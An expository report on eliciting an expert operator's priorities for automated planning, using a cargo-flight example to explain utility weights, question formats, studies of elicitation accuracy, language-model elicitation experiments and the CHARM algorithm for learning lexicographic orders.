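# Learning an expert's priorities from a few questions to guide automated planning

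## The problem and its basic terms

Automated planning is the use of software to work out a course of action, such as the route and crew for a cargo flight or the order of jobs on a factory floor. For most real tasks, many plans would work, but the expert responsible for the result likes some far better than others. This report calls the expert whose priorities the planner should follow the operator. Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions chosen for that purpose. In planning, the operator answers a few questions, mostly choices between two candidate plans. A program infers the operator's priorities from the answers, and the planner uses them for the current task and similar ones. The methods come from decision theory and the study of human judgment, and some date from the 1950s.

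### Why a valid plan can be the wrong one

A plan is a sequence of actions that someone can carry out from the current situation to achieve the goal. A hard constraint is a condition that every plan must meet. For example, an aircraft cannot fly beyond the range that its load and fuel allow, and a crew may not work past its duty limit. A plan that meets every hard constraint is valid. Hard constraints do not rank the valid plans.

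That matters because valid plans are often plentiful. In *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) observed that in many real settings the hard part is finding the plans that suit the user. In their example, a woman named Claire wants to be at home and no longer hungry. She can cook, order a meal in or go to a restaurant. A planner given only her goal could return any of these, including a restaurant trip on an evening when she would much rather stay in.

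The planner still has to return a plan, so its programmers give it a measure to optimise. If that measure is total route time but the operator cares most about where the crew sleeps, the operator will reject valid plans whenever the two conflict. Turning the operator's priority into another hard constraint is a clumsy fix. For example, if late delivery is forbidden, the planner has no plan to return when every route is late, and when only one route is on time, it must choose that route even if it takes thirty extra flying hours.

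### Four valid plans for one mission

*Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences* (Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of such a choice to illustrate a system that learns the priorities of air-mission planners. A cargo aircraft flies from its home base to the naval air station at Norfolk, picks up a load, delivers it to Djibouti and returns empty. The planning software found four valid plans, which use different stops for fuel and rest.

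| Plan | Hours late | Flying hours | Crew | Rest stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41 | Augmented | Reasonable |
| 2 | 2 | 42 | Augmented | Preferred |
| 3 | 0 | 43 | Augmented | Reasonable |
| 4 | 4 | 44 | Basic | Undesirable |

Each column after the first is a plan feature, a measurable property that an operator can use to compare plans. Lateness is the time past the required delivery time, and is zero for early arrivals. Flying hours are an estimate of cost. An augmented crew has extra members, which permits longer non-stop flights. The last column rates how desirable the stops are for crew rest.

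An operator who puts punctuality first picks plan 3, one who puts cost first picks plan 1, and one who puts rest first picks plan 2. Plan 4 is the latest, the longest in the air and the worst for rest, so the only reason to choose it is its basic crew. Yaman and colleagues describe an operator who puts crew type first and takes plan 4 even though the aircraft will be away an extra day. That choice makes sense only if the operator prefers a basic crew, perhaps to keep the extra members free for other flights. An operator who prefers an augmented crew would not choose plan 4 however they ranked the features, because it would be the worst of the four on every one. So a program has to learn which option an operator prefers on each feature, as well as how much the feature matters. It can assume that operators prefer less lateness, but someone has to ask which crew type they prefer.

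### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a particular person's comparison of options, such as an operator liking plan 3 better than plan 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word in this sense and distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that plan 3 is better. A utility function gives each plan a number, higher for plans the operator prefers. Most commonly, the number is a weighted sum of the plan's features, where a feature's weight is how much one unit of it changes the sum.

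The cargo mission shows how weights pick a plan. Suppose the operator does not mind which crew flies, which puts plan 4 out of the running. Take one flying hour as the unit. Let *a* be the number of flying hours the operator would spend to avoid one hour of lateness, and let *r* be the number the operator would spend to move the crew from reasonable rest stops to preferred ones. Then

utility = *r* (for preferred stops only) − *a* × hours late − flying hours

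and three operators with different weights reach three different decisions:

| *a* | *r* | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −44 | −47 | −43 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −42 | −43 | −43 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −42 | −40 | −43 | 2 |

Doubling every weight would double every total but leave each operator's choice unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

Adding features up relies on an assumption about the operator that can be false. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, stated the main condition, preferential independence, which requires that the rate at which someone would trade one feature for another not depend on the levels of the other features. An operator violates this condition if they would accept an hour's delay to save two flying hours when the crew is well rested, but not when it is tired. Keeney thought that the simple forms could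 still be a good approximation then, and they need far fewer questions than the alternatives.

### Why operators do not just write their priorities down

In principle, the operator could supply *a* and *r* before the planner runs, but decision analysts have long found quantifying preferences the awkward part of their work. Keeney divided decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. He considered quantifying preferences the weakest step.

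One reason is that people rarely think in exact trade-offs. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, noted that users find these values hard to give, though they can often tell which feature matters more. For example, a business traveller will say that the length of a flight matters much more than its price, but that does not determine whether to pay another 400 dollars to arrive two hours sooner.

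The rate may not exist yet, either. An operator who has never had to weigh a bad rest stop against a six-hour delay may have no view on how to trade one for the other. Sometimes reflection would produce one. In other cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question could have several answers, or the person cannot measure the two things on a common scale at all. Priorities also shift with the situation, and Yaman and colleagues point out that rewriting a planner's code to keep up is impractical when lives may depend on the software.

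A full utility function also requires a large amount of information from the expert. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, remarked that users may have neither the ability nor the patience to state one. Much of the effort would be wasted, because a full utility function covers combinations of features that no valid plan has.

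On large problems, a planner cannot avoid the question of priorities by showing the operator every valid plan. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that finding even one plan can take a lot of computation, and they doubted that a person could pick out the best plan from a long list. They proposed showing a small set of plans that is likely to include the operator's favourite. To select that set well, the planner still needs some idea of what the operator cares about.

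### Asking, and watching

Most elicitation methods rely on pairwise comparisons, in which an operator sees two plans and chooses the better one. Plans 1 and 3 have the same crew type and equally good rest stops, so a choice between them isolates one trade-off. Plan 3 reduces lateness by an hour but adds two flying hours. If the operator chooses Plan 3 and the answer is accurate, then *a* is greater than 2. The operator doesn't have to give a number.

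Comparisons can also test a utility function obtained in another way. Keeney describes a study of landing safety in which Yntema and Klem fitted a utility function for each of twenty US Air Force pilots over cloud ceiling, visibility and the fuel left at touchdown. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations and compared the pilot's choices with those the function implied. They judged the match satisfactory.

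Answers of this kind are stated preferences: what a person says they want, or says they would choose. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices made in real work, for instance from a log of the missions an operator approved. A pairwise comparison on a screen yields a stated preference, even though the operator makes a choice, because the choice is hypothetical. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Economists largely did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In planning, there is good reason to keep the two kinds of evidence apart, since an operator may have approved plan 1 last month only because nobody had found plan 3. Answers to hypothetical questions have their own faults, including the biases that psychologists have documented in expert judgment.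 The practical reason to ask questions is speed. Boutilier and colleagues note that methods that rely only on observed behaviour often need a great deal of data before they support a firm conclusion.

### Four traditions

Researchers in four fields have worked on versions of this problem, mostly for uses other than automated planning. One of them, decision analysis, deals with a few people who face weighty decisions. Its classic text, Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), describes how decision makers can systematically probe their own feelings to arrive at trade-offs between goals that have no common unit.

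Marketing researchers faced the opposite situation, with hundreds or thousands of respondents and little time for each. Their method, conjoint analysis, infers the value of each product feature from people's judgments of whole products. In *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, Green, Krieger and Wind (2001) trace it to a 1964 paper on measurement by Luce and Tukey and to a 1971 article by Green and Rao that brought it into marketing. They describe a study of credit cards with twelve features and 186,624 possible combinations. The designers picked 64 combinations, enough to estimate the separate effect of every feature level, and each respondent judged only eight of them.

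In psychology, policy capturing infers the weights that would reproduce an expert's judgments from the judgments themselves. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace it to a 1955 paper by Hammond on clinicians who estimated patients' intelligence from a Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of 39 others. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, cautioned that a weighted sum can accurately describe how judgments vary with the information without describing what goes through the clinician's mind.

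Inverse reinforcement learning, the youngest of these lines of work, comes from artificial intelligence. It concerns tasks that take many steps, such as driving, where the utility function is called a reward function and value is summed over the steps. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it, and found that many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well.

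### Good enough to choose, or exactly right

Despite that finding, a planner can often choose well with weights that are only roughly known. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when an expert's reward function is a weighted sum of known features, their algorithm produces behaviour that scores close to the expert's under that function, even though it may never recover the weights. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a near-optimal decision often takes only a fraction of the information that the optimal one would, so the reason to ask another question is that the answer might improve the decision.

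On the cargo mission, suppose the operator prefers plan 3 to plan 1 and to plan 2. The first answer implies that *a* is greater than 2, and the second that *r* is less than 2*a* − 1. Both weights remain very uncertain (*a* could be 3 or 300), but every pair of weights that fits the answers makes plan 3 the best of the three, so knowing the weights more precisely would not change the decision.

With three plans, two comparisons find the favourite without any utility function. Weights become useful when there are thousands of plans, or when the next mission brings plans that the operator has never seen. In those cases, the remaining uncertainty about the weights can matter. For example, the next mission might offer one plan that is an hour late and another that is on time but needs ten more flying hours, with crew and rest stops the same. An operator whose *a* is 3 should take the late plan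 and one whose *a* is 300 should take the on-time plan, yet both would have given the same two earlier answers.

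## What to ask the expert: priorities in words or choices between plans

The two comparisons on the cargo mission could not separate an operator who would spend 3 flying hours to avoid an hour of lateness from one who would spend 300. A different kind of question could separate them: if a late plan saves ten flying hours, how late would it have to be before the operator liked it no better than the on-time plan? The first operator should answer three hours and twenty minutes, and the second should answer two minutes. But people find this kind of question slow and difficult, and their answers tend to be wrong in a particular direction. Other kinds of question are easier but reveal less or produce other errors.

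### What each kind of answer implies

In this table, *a* and *r* are the cargo mission's weights for lateness and for preferred rest stops, both in flying hours.

| Form of question | What the operator does | What the answer gives | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weights | States *a* and *r*, or divides 100 points among the features | A value for every weight | One number per feature, each hard to judge |
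| Swing weighting | Scores the improvement of each feature from its worst level to its best | A value for every weight, after dividing by the size of the improvement | One score per feature |
| Matching | Adjusts one feature until two plans are equally good | One equation, such as *a* = 4 | High |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two plans | One inequality, such as *a* > 2 | Low |
| Choice from several | Picks the best of *k* plans | *k* − 1 inequalities | Grows with *k* |
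| Rating | Scores one plan, for example from 1 to 9 | A rough value for the plan's total utility | Low |
| Standard gamble | Sets the odds at which a gamble is as good as a certain outcome | The utility of the certain outcome, including attitude to risk | High |
| Criticism | Names what is wrong with a plan | Which feature to improve, but seldom by how much | Low, once there is a plan to criticise |
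| Free description | Writes or talks about what makes a good plan | Features, rules and exceptions, mostly without numbers | A few minutes, plus the work of translation |
| Past decisions | Nothing new | The chosen plan was at least as good as those the operator turned down | None for the operator |

Direct weights mean little until someone specifies how much of each feature is at stake. Plans 1 to 3 differ by up to two hours of lateness and up to two flying hours, so an operator who gives 80 points to lateness and 20 to flying time implies that *a* is 4. Suppose the plans for the next mission differ by up to six hours of lateness and still by up to two flying hours. If the operator gives 80 and 20 again out of habit, he or she now implies that *a* is only 1⅓.

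In swing weighting, the question includes each feature's range. The operator imagines a plan with every feature at its worst level: two hours late, 43 flying hours, and reasonable rather than preferred stops. They then choose the one feature they would most want to raise to its best level. Say they choose lateness, which gets 100 points. They score the other improvements against it, giving 25 points for saving two flying hours and 50 for the preferred stops. Lateness is then worth 50 points an hour and flying time 12.5 points an hour, so *a* and *r* are both 4.

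Matching and pairwise comparison differ by one mathematical symbol. Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for one plan's features, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the other's, and *w*₁, *w*₂ for the weights. If the operator prefers the first plan, then

*w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂) + … > 0

and if they judge the plans equally good, the sum equals 0. With *n* features and one weight fixed as the unit, *n* − 1 well-chosen matching answers determine all the other weights. Comparisons only narrow the weights down. If a program knows that *a* lies between 0 and 16, each comparison can at best halve the range, so it takes four to reach a width of 1. Picking plan 3 from all three at once gives the same two inequalities as the two earlier comparisons, but leaves open whether plan 1 beats plan 2. If the operator goes on to rank plan 1 second, the program also learns that *r* is less than *a* + 1.

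All of these questions treat the outcome of a plan as certain, whereas a standard gamble has the operator compare a certain outcome with a risky one. For example, the operator compares arriving two hours late with a gamble that gets the load there on time with probability *p* and six hours late otherwise. On-time arrival is assigned a utility of 1 and arriving six hours late a utility of 0. If the operator finds the two options equally good when *p* is 0.8, then arriving two hours late has a utility of 0.8. A weighted sum would put it at 0.67, because two hours is a third of the way to six. This operator would rather accept a moderate delay than risk a long one, which the planner needs to account for when some plans depend on a tight connection. When outcomes are nearly certain, standard gambles make the operator think a lot about probabilities for little benefit.

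Criticism works differently, because the operator chooses what to talk about. "Good stops, but it gets in too late" implies that the same plan with an earlier arrival would be better, but not how many flying hours the earlier arrival is worth. If the operator doesn't mention flying time, it could have been fine, or the lateness could have been so bad that nothing else mattered. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues for criticism over scores with the example of a baker. A baker who hears only that a cake earned four out of five has to keep trying variations, while one who hears what was wrong can keep the parts that worked.

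A description in the expert's own words can express wishes that a weighted sum cannot. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) gives a sample description from a student choosing courses. The student wants classes close together to get an extra day off, prefers morning labs, wants courses A and B together, and needs exactly one of D and E. The value of D depends on whether E is already in the schedule, so no fixed weight for D can be right. But a person or program must turn phrases like "strongly prefer" into numbers.

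Past decisions cost the operator nothing, but they imply inequalities only if the log also shows which plans the operator turned down.

### Known priorities, expressed three ways

Researchers can't easily measure which form of question is most accurate, because they can't check the answers against a person's true priorities. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, avoided this problem by telling people which priorities to express. They asked 80 MBA students to imagine working for a company that sells ski holidays. Bar graphs showed how much the company valued each level of five features, such as price, slope quality and the chance of good snow. The students practised with feedback, and the graphs stayed on the screen throughout the test. Each student then rated 18 holidays from 1 to 9, made 18 choices from sets of three, and did 18 matching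 tasks, in which they set the level of the most important feature so that two holidays were equally good. Part of their pay depended on accuracy.

The researchers pooled the answers, calculated the weights the answers implied, and compared them with the company's. In the first study, going from the worst level of a feature to the middle was worth as much as going from the middle to the best. A second study, with 60 students, made the two steps unequal for every feature except the most important. Each percentage in the table is the error relative to the company's true value.

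| | Choice from three | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the most important feature, study 1 | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Weight of the most important feature, study 2 | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Share of a feature's value in the step from worst to middle, study 1 | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Share of a feature's value in the step from worst to middle, study 2 | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Seconds per answer, study 1 | 19 | 11 | 26 |
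| Seconds per answer, study 2 | 48 | 20 | 53 |

Matching gave far too much weight to the feature that the students adjusted. Huber and colleagues think this is probably because people start from equal levels of that feature and do not adjust it far enough. On the cargo mission, an operator who would accept half an hour of lateness to save two flying hours might stop at twenty minutes. The program would then conclude that *a* is 6 when it is really 4. If the question instead asked how many flying hours the operator would add to avoid an hour of lateness, the same habit would make *a* too low, so the true value should lie between the answers to the two questions.

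The error can be much larger when people match in money. Huber and colleagues cite a 1991 comparison by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, in which pricing everything in dollars made price look ten times as important as three other methods did, including swing weighting. But matching closely tracked the weights of the features that the students did not adjust. An operator who expresses the importance of both lateness and rest stops in flying hours may therefore understate both but still get the ratio between them about right.

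Choices, by contrast, gave roughly the right weight to the most important feature (the shortfalls for choice and rating were not statistically significant) but exaggerated the difference between bad and middling levels. Huber and colleagues suggest that people reject any option that has a bad level on some feature, or that they see bad levels as losses. A planner using weights from such choices would spend too many flying hours avoiding undesirable rest stops and too few replacing reasonable stops with preferred ones. Choices and ratings also made the three most important features look closer in importance than they were.

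The students found choices the easiest and most realistic of the three tasks, and felt most confident about them. Ratings took the least time, but in the second study they differed little between cases where the step from worst to middle was the larger one and cases where it was the smaller one.

These results apply only partly to pairwise comparison, since the students chose from three holidays. But the matching task began with a choice between two, which took 12 seconds in the first study, and setting the level took another 14. At those speeds, four comparisons take about 48 seconds and one matching answer takes 26. Matching is therefore faster for estimating a weight, and the reason to prefer comparisons is the kind of error matching introduces. Real operators will probably do worse than these students with any method, because they must also work out what their priorities are.

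### Showing plans to people who cannot state their trade-offs

Experts may need to see some plans before they can work out their priorities. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might happily eat somewhere rated 3.3 for less than half the price, but not be able to say so in advance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, tested how language models handle this problem. In their setup, a request becomes a list of conditions, and the planner considers only plans that meet all of them. Before planning starts, a language model can consult the user and revise the list. It may add a trade-off, for instance by lowering the minimum rating to 3.3 for restaurants where a meal costs less than 30 dollars on average.

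The user is a program with a hidden profile of six preferences, each weighted 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high importance. A plan's strengths on one preference can make up for weaknesses on another. The program accepts a plan if its utility is at least that of the best plan the original request allows, minus a small tolerance. It also treats one condition as non-negotiable. A separate language model puts each verdict into a sentence or two, without numbers. The model doing the revising can get at most ten responses in total, counting both answers to questions and verdicts on plans.

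Because the profile is fixed, the researchers could calculate whether the user would accept each possible plan. They scored each revised list on recall (the share of plans acceptable to the user that the list allows) and precision (the share of plans the list allows that are acceptable to the user). Both measures give more weight to plans the user would clearly accept or reject. F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100 and is low if either is low.

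Writing one correct trade-off into the request made the planning models produce acceptable plans much more often. The largest gain was on 88 travel tasks, where one model's success rate rose from 12% to 55%. A second model rose from 14% to 47% on those tasks, and on 87 shopping tasks the two models rose from 26% to 38% and from 22% to 57%. The researchers built every task around a trade-off that mattered, so these figures measure how much omitting one can lower the success rate, but not how often real requests omit one. Dropping all the conditions left only 8% of travel tasks with an acceptable plan.

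When language models could choose their own approach, they mostly failed to find the trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen combinations of model and software on the travel tasks, and the best reached a recall of 32%, compared with 54% for the correct trade-off. Three quarters of the models' actions were checking plans without the user or asking questions, and only a tenth were showing the user a plan. The researchers then restricted one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to one approach at a time. The table gives averages over the 88 travel tasks.

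| Approach | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceptable plan delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Asking about preferences | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Revising without the user | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Showing one excluded plan at a time | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Showing pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
| Correct trade-off written in | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |

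Showing excluded plans beat asking by 9.7 points of F1, and by 11.2 points with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the benefit came early. One verdict doubled the share of acceptable plans, and that share stopped rising after about four units, even though recall kept growing. By then the planner had enough good plans to choose from, and the remaining problem was the bad plans that the looser conditions also let through.

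One trip, from Newark to Savannah, shows how asking failed. The request limited restaurants to two cuisines on average, which left three of 23 restaurants. The user cared little about that limit and a great deal about the cost of meals. The model that could only ask used all ten questions and changed nothing. It learned that the user generally preferred fewer cuisines, but not that the user would accept more cuisines in exchange for cheaper food. The model that showed plans offered one whose restaurants averaged three cuisines, and the user accepted it.

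That comparison put questions at a disadvantage, though. The asking model could find out only which direction the user preferred on a feature, or whether the feature mattered. It was not allowed to ask about cutoffs or trade-offs, which ruled out matching questions like "how many more cuisines would you accept if meals cost half as much?" The experiment shows that verdicts on plans worked better than vague questions about single features, but not how they compare with matching or swing weighting. A simulated user with a fixed utility function could not settle that anyway, because the doubt is about whether real people can answer such questions.

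Showing plans also has limits. Even when instructed to test trade-offs with pairs of plans, the model ended with a sensible trade-off on only 28 of the 88 tasks. Showing excluded plans gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a much higher F1 than letting it choose its own approach, but the share of acceptable plans was about the same.

Zhang and colleagues checked the simulated user against people by asking 20 students to choose plans for a traveller described in a profile. Each student judged six pairs of plans, one that met the traveller's original request and one that did not. In half the pairs, the plan that did not meet the request offered a trade-off the simulated user would accept. In the other half, it offered a decoy, an improvement in something the traveller did not care about. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. The simulated user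 matched 76% of individual choices, and no fixed set of answers could have matched more, because the students sometimes disagreed with each other. So people who read the profile mostly make the same choices as the program. However, the students were not choosing their own trips, and the study did not test whether real travellers talk like the simulated one.

### What words do better

Showing plans works when the features to vary are already known, but it is a slow way to discover a feature that nobody has mentioned. Questions in words have worked well for that. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model question each participant for five minutes, an approach they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In different versions, the model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the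 person to judge. A language model then used the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases. The tasks were recommending news articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses are valid.

On the news and email tasks, open-ended questions led to better predictions than either descriptions participants wrote unaided or examples they labelled. On the moral task, the questions did about as well as the written descriptions. Participants also reported that answering took less effort than writing or labelling, and that the questions raised points they had not thought of. An example in the paper suggests why. A reader writes that they like science and dislike finance, but forgets to mention sport. When the model asks about hobbies, the reader says they play tennis and read a lot about it. Someone choosing between pairs of articles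 might not see one about tennis for a long time.

Research on recommending items also supports describing preferences in words. In 2023, *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* showed that language models could make competitive recommendations from described preferences for people with almost no history. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared written profiles of what users like with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from the records of people who made similar choices. The written profiles predicted new users' preferences much better and remained competitive as users' histories grew. Combining the two worked best.

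Cruz and colleagues also had a language model turn each profile into a short table of features, and the table kept most of the profile's predictive power. This is encouraging for planning because a planner needs features it can compute. The evidence is indirect, however, because it comes from recommendation, which means predicting whether someone will like an item. Choosing a cargo plan can depend on whether an hour is worth two flying hours or four, and a description good enough to recommend a book may not include that number.

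The results are consistent if words are better for finding out which features matter, and reactions to plans are better for finding out how much each one matters. In 2024, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* proposed a similar division in a system called OPEN, in which a language model picks the relevant features and a statistical method chooses informative questions about them. For the cargo planner, first asking "what would make you turn down a plan that works?" could reveal that the operator wants to keep the extra crew members free. The program could then use comparisons to estimate *a* and *r*. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues each tested one half of that sequence, on travellers, shoppers and readers rather than operators.

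### Missing facts and missing priorities

An operator may also reject a plan because of information the planner does not have. Suppose they choose plan 1 over plan 3. If they did so because flying hours matter more to them than punctuality, then *a* is less than 2. But they may have heard that a refuelling stop on plan 3 is closed this week. If the program treats that choice as evidence about priorities, it will keep giving the operator late plans after the stop has reopened.

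*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. Before submitting a plan, a language model can ask an operator about notes that are missing from the records. Of the 235 notes, 112 change a number in the records, 58 add a constraint and 43 make something unavailable. Only 21 change what the plan should optimise, and some of those are new prices rather than the operator's wishes. Because the benchmark is almost entirely about facts, a high score would not show that a model can learn priorities.

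Tang and colleagues offer a precise way to tell which questions are worth asking. For each note, they computed how badly the safest plan could turn out if the planner did not know whether the note was true. If one plan is best either way, the result is zero and there is no need to ask. In one task, a note that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40 changes the best plan, but a note that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as urgent, does not. The same test applies to questions about priorities.

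The four language models tested were poor at telling such notes apart. Before submitting a plan, the three that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the notes that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes that did not. Across all four, the first plan broke a constraint on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every note from the start. The rules made asking harder than it might be in an office, because operators answered only questions about a specific object, whereas a real dispatcher might well answer a general "anything else I should know?"

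Tang and colleagues also compared simulated operators with people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions, using notes, and could check whether each plan met the true conditions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it. A language model with simple instructions to play the operator left the fact out only 7% of the time. The participants were not working dispatchers, so the rate among experts could be higher or lower. The final plans differed little, with 7.6% breaking a constraint with human operators and 6.1% with the simulated one.

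Unexplained rejections are a bigger problem for a program that learns priorities, because it can't tell whether the operator dislikes a plan or knows that it will fail. A sensible follow-up is to ask whether the plan would work. If the operator answers that the refuelling stop is closed, the program should correct its records and leave its estimate of *a* unchanged. If the plan would work, the rejection is evidence about the operator's priorities, and the choice of plan 1 over plan 3 implies that *a* is less than 2.

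## Learning a strict order of priorities

The simplest model that a program can fit to an operator's choices is a list of features ranked from most to least important, with no weights. Under this lexicographic order, the operator prefers whichever plan is better on the top feature, however bad it is on everything else. The second feature counts only when the plans tie on the first, and the third only when they tie on both. Dictionaries sort words by their letters in the same way.

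*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper about a chat interface for optimising several objectives at once, writes the rule as a series of searches. Let *z*₁(*x*) be the score of plan *x* on the top feature, *z*₂(*x*) its score on the second, and so on, with higher scores better. Then

*v*₁ = the highest *z*₁(*x*) of any valid plan

*v*ₖ = the highest *z*ₖ(*x*) of any valid plan that scores *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ₋₁ on the features above

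For the cargo mission, an operator might rank crew type first, preferring augmented to basic, and lateness second. The first search keeps plans 1, 2 and 3. The second keeps only plan 3, because it is on time, so the other two features don't affect the choice.

### How much one choice reveals

Four features can stand in 24 different orders. If the program already knows that the operator prefers an augmented crew, each order leads to one of three plans:

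| Top feature | Second feature | Plan chosen | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Any | 3 | 6 |
| Rest stops | Any | 2 | 6 |
| Flying hours | Any | 1 | 6 |
| Crew type | Lateness | 3 | 2 |
| Crew type | Rest stops | 2 | 2 |
| Crew type | Flying hours | 1 | 2 |

An operator who chooses plan 3 therefore rules out 16 orders and leaves eight. In all eight, lateness ranks above both rest stops and flying hours. Crew type could rank anywhere, because the three plans worth considering have the same crew. An operator who ranks crew type last could still pick plan 3, so the choice doesn't establish Yaman and colleagues' conclusion that lateness and crew type are the two most important features.

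Asking the operator to rank all four plans would not help, because the eight orders all rank them 3, 1, 2, 4. The next question needs different plans. If the operator's preferred crew is also unknown, there are 48 possibilities at the start instead of 24. Choosing plan 3 then leaves 14, while choosing plan 4 leaves six and shows that crew type comes first and that the operator prefers the basic crew.

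A program that learns an order can finish because the number of orders is finite, whereas a program that learns weights can always narrow their ranges further. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, put the number of comparisons needed in the worst case at about log₂(*n*!) for *n* features with two levels each, which is five for four features and 22 for ten. A good first question splits the features in half. On the cargo mission, one plan could be on time with an augmented crew but have bad stops and a long route, and the other could be late with a basic crew but have good stops and a short route. The operator's choice shows which pair contains the top feature, leaving 12 of the 24 possible orders.

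Not knowing which level of a feature the operator prefers adds at most one question per feature. Many more questions are needed if the order of the features can change. Booth and colleagues give the example of a computer buyer who cares more about colour than about the disc drive when choosing a laptop, but more about the drive when choosing a desktop. If every feature can change the order of the ones below it in this way, their formula gives roughly 750 comparisons for ten features instead of 22.

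So a few questions are enough only if the operator has one fixed order, and many people do not. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, had 69 MBA students rate 16 laptops that differed in price, memory, brand, processor and hard drive. A strict order described 14 of the students. Another 28 fitted an order in which some levels of a feature counted as equal; one student, for example, wanted a branded laptop but did not care whether it was a Dell or a Compaq. Four fitted orders that ranked single levels instead of whole features, and 23 needed a weighted sum. The number of students with a strict order may be lower than 14, because the researchers assigned a student a weighted sum only if it fitted significantly better, which is hard to show with 16 ratings.

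### How CHARM learns an order

Yaman and colleagues learn the order with an algorithm called CHARM, which Yaman, Walsh, Littman and desJardins published in 2011. An earlier version appears in Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008), *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*. It takes a set of answered comparisons and works as follows:

1. Give every feature rank 1, the most important.
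2. Take one comparison and find the features on which the two plans differ. Of these, only the ones with the best rank vote, each for the plan it favours.
3. If the plan that the operator chose gets the most votes, change nothing. If it loses or the vote is even, move each feature that voted for the other plan down by one rank.
4. Go through all the comparisons again and again until a full pass changes nothing.

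Suppose the operator has chosen plan 3 over plan 1 and plan 3 over plan 2.

| Comparison | Votes for plan 3 | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, 3 over 1 | Lateness | Flying hours | Flying hours drops to rank 2 |
| First pass, 3 over 2 | Lateness | Rest stops | Rest stops drops to rank 2 |
| Second pass, 3 over 1 | Lateness | None | No change |
| Second pass, 3 over 2 | Lateness | None | No change |

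Flying hours also favours plan 2 over plan 3, but by then it has dropped to rank 2, so it has no vote. The algorithm stops with lateness and crew type at rank 1 and the other two at rank 2. Crew type is still at rank 1 only because it has had no chance to vote wrongly, which is probably why Yaman and colleagues count it among the two most important features. The ranks allow four of the eight orders that fit the operator's choices and exclude the four in which crew type comes third or last.

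A later answer can correct this. Suppose two plans are equally late and have equally good stops, but one has an augmented crew and the other has a basic crew and saves five flying hours. The operator chooses the one with fewer flying hours. Crew type has the only vote, which goes to the wrong plan, so it drops to rank 2. On the next pass, its vote ties with that of flying hours. The tie counts as another mistake, so crew type drops to rank 3. Flying hours then decides the comparison, and the ranks stop changing.

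The method works because no feature that matters to the operator can fall below its true rank. A feature that votes for the wrong plan must truly rank below the feature that decided the operator's choice. The deciding feature has not fallen below its own true rank, and the feature that voted for the wrong plan was level with it or higher, so moving that feature down one step cannot take it below its true rank. This also limits the number of mistakes, because each one adds at least 1 to the sum of the ranks. With four features that all matter, the sum starts at 4 and can never exceed 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so CHARM makes at most six mistakes however many comparisons it processes.

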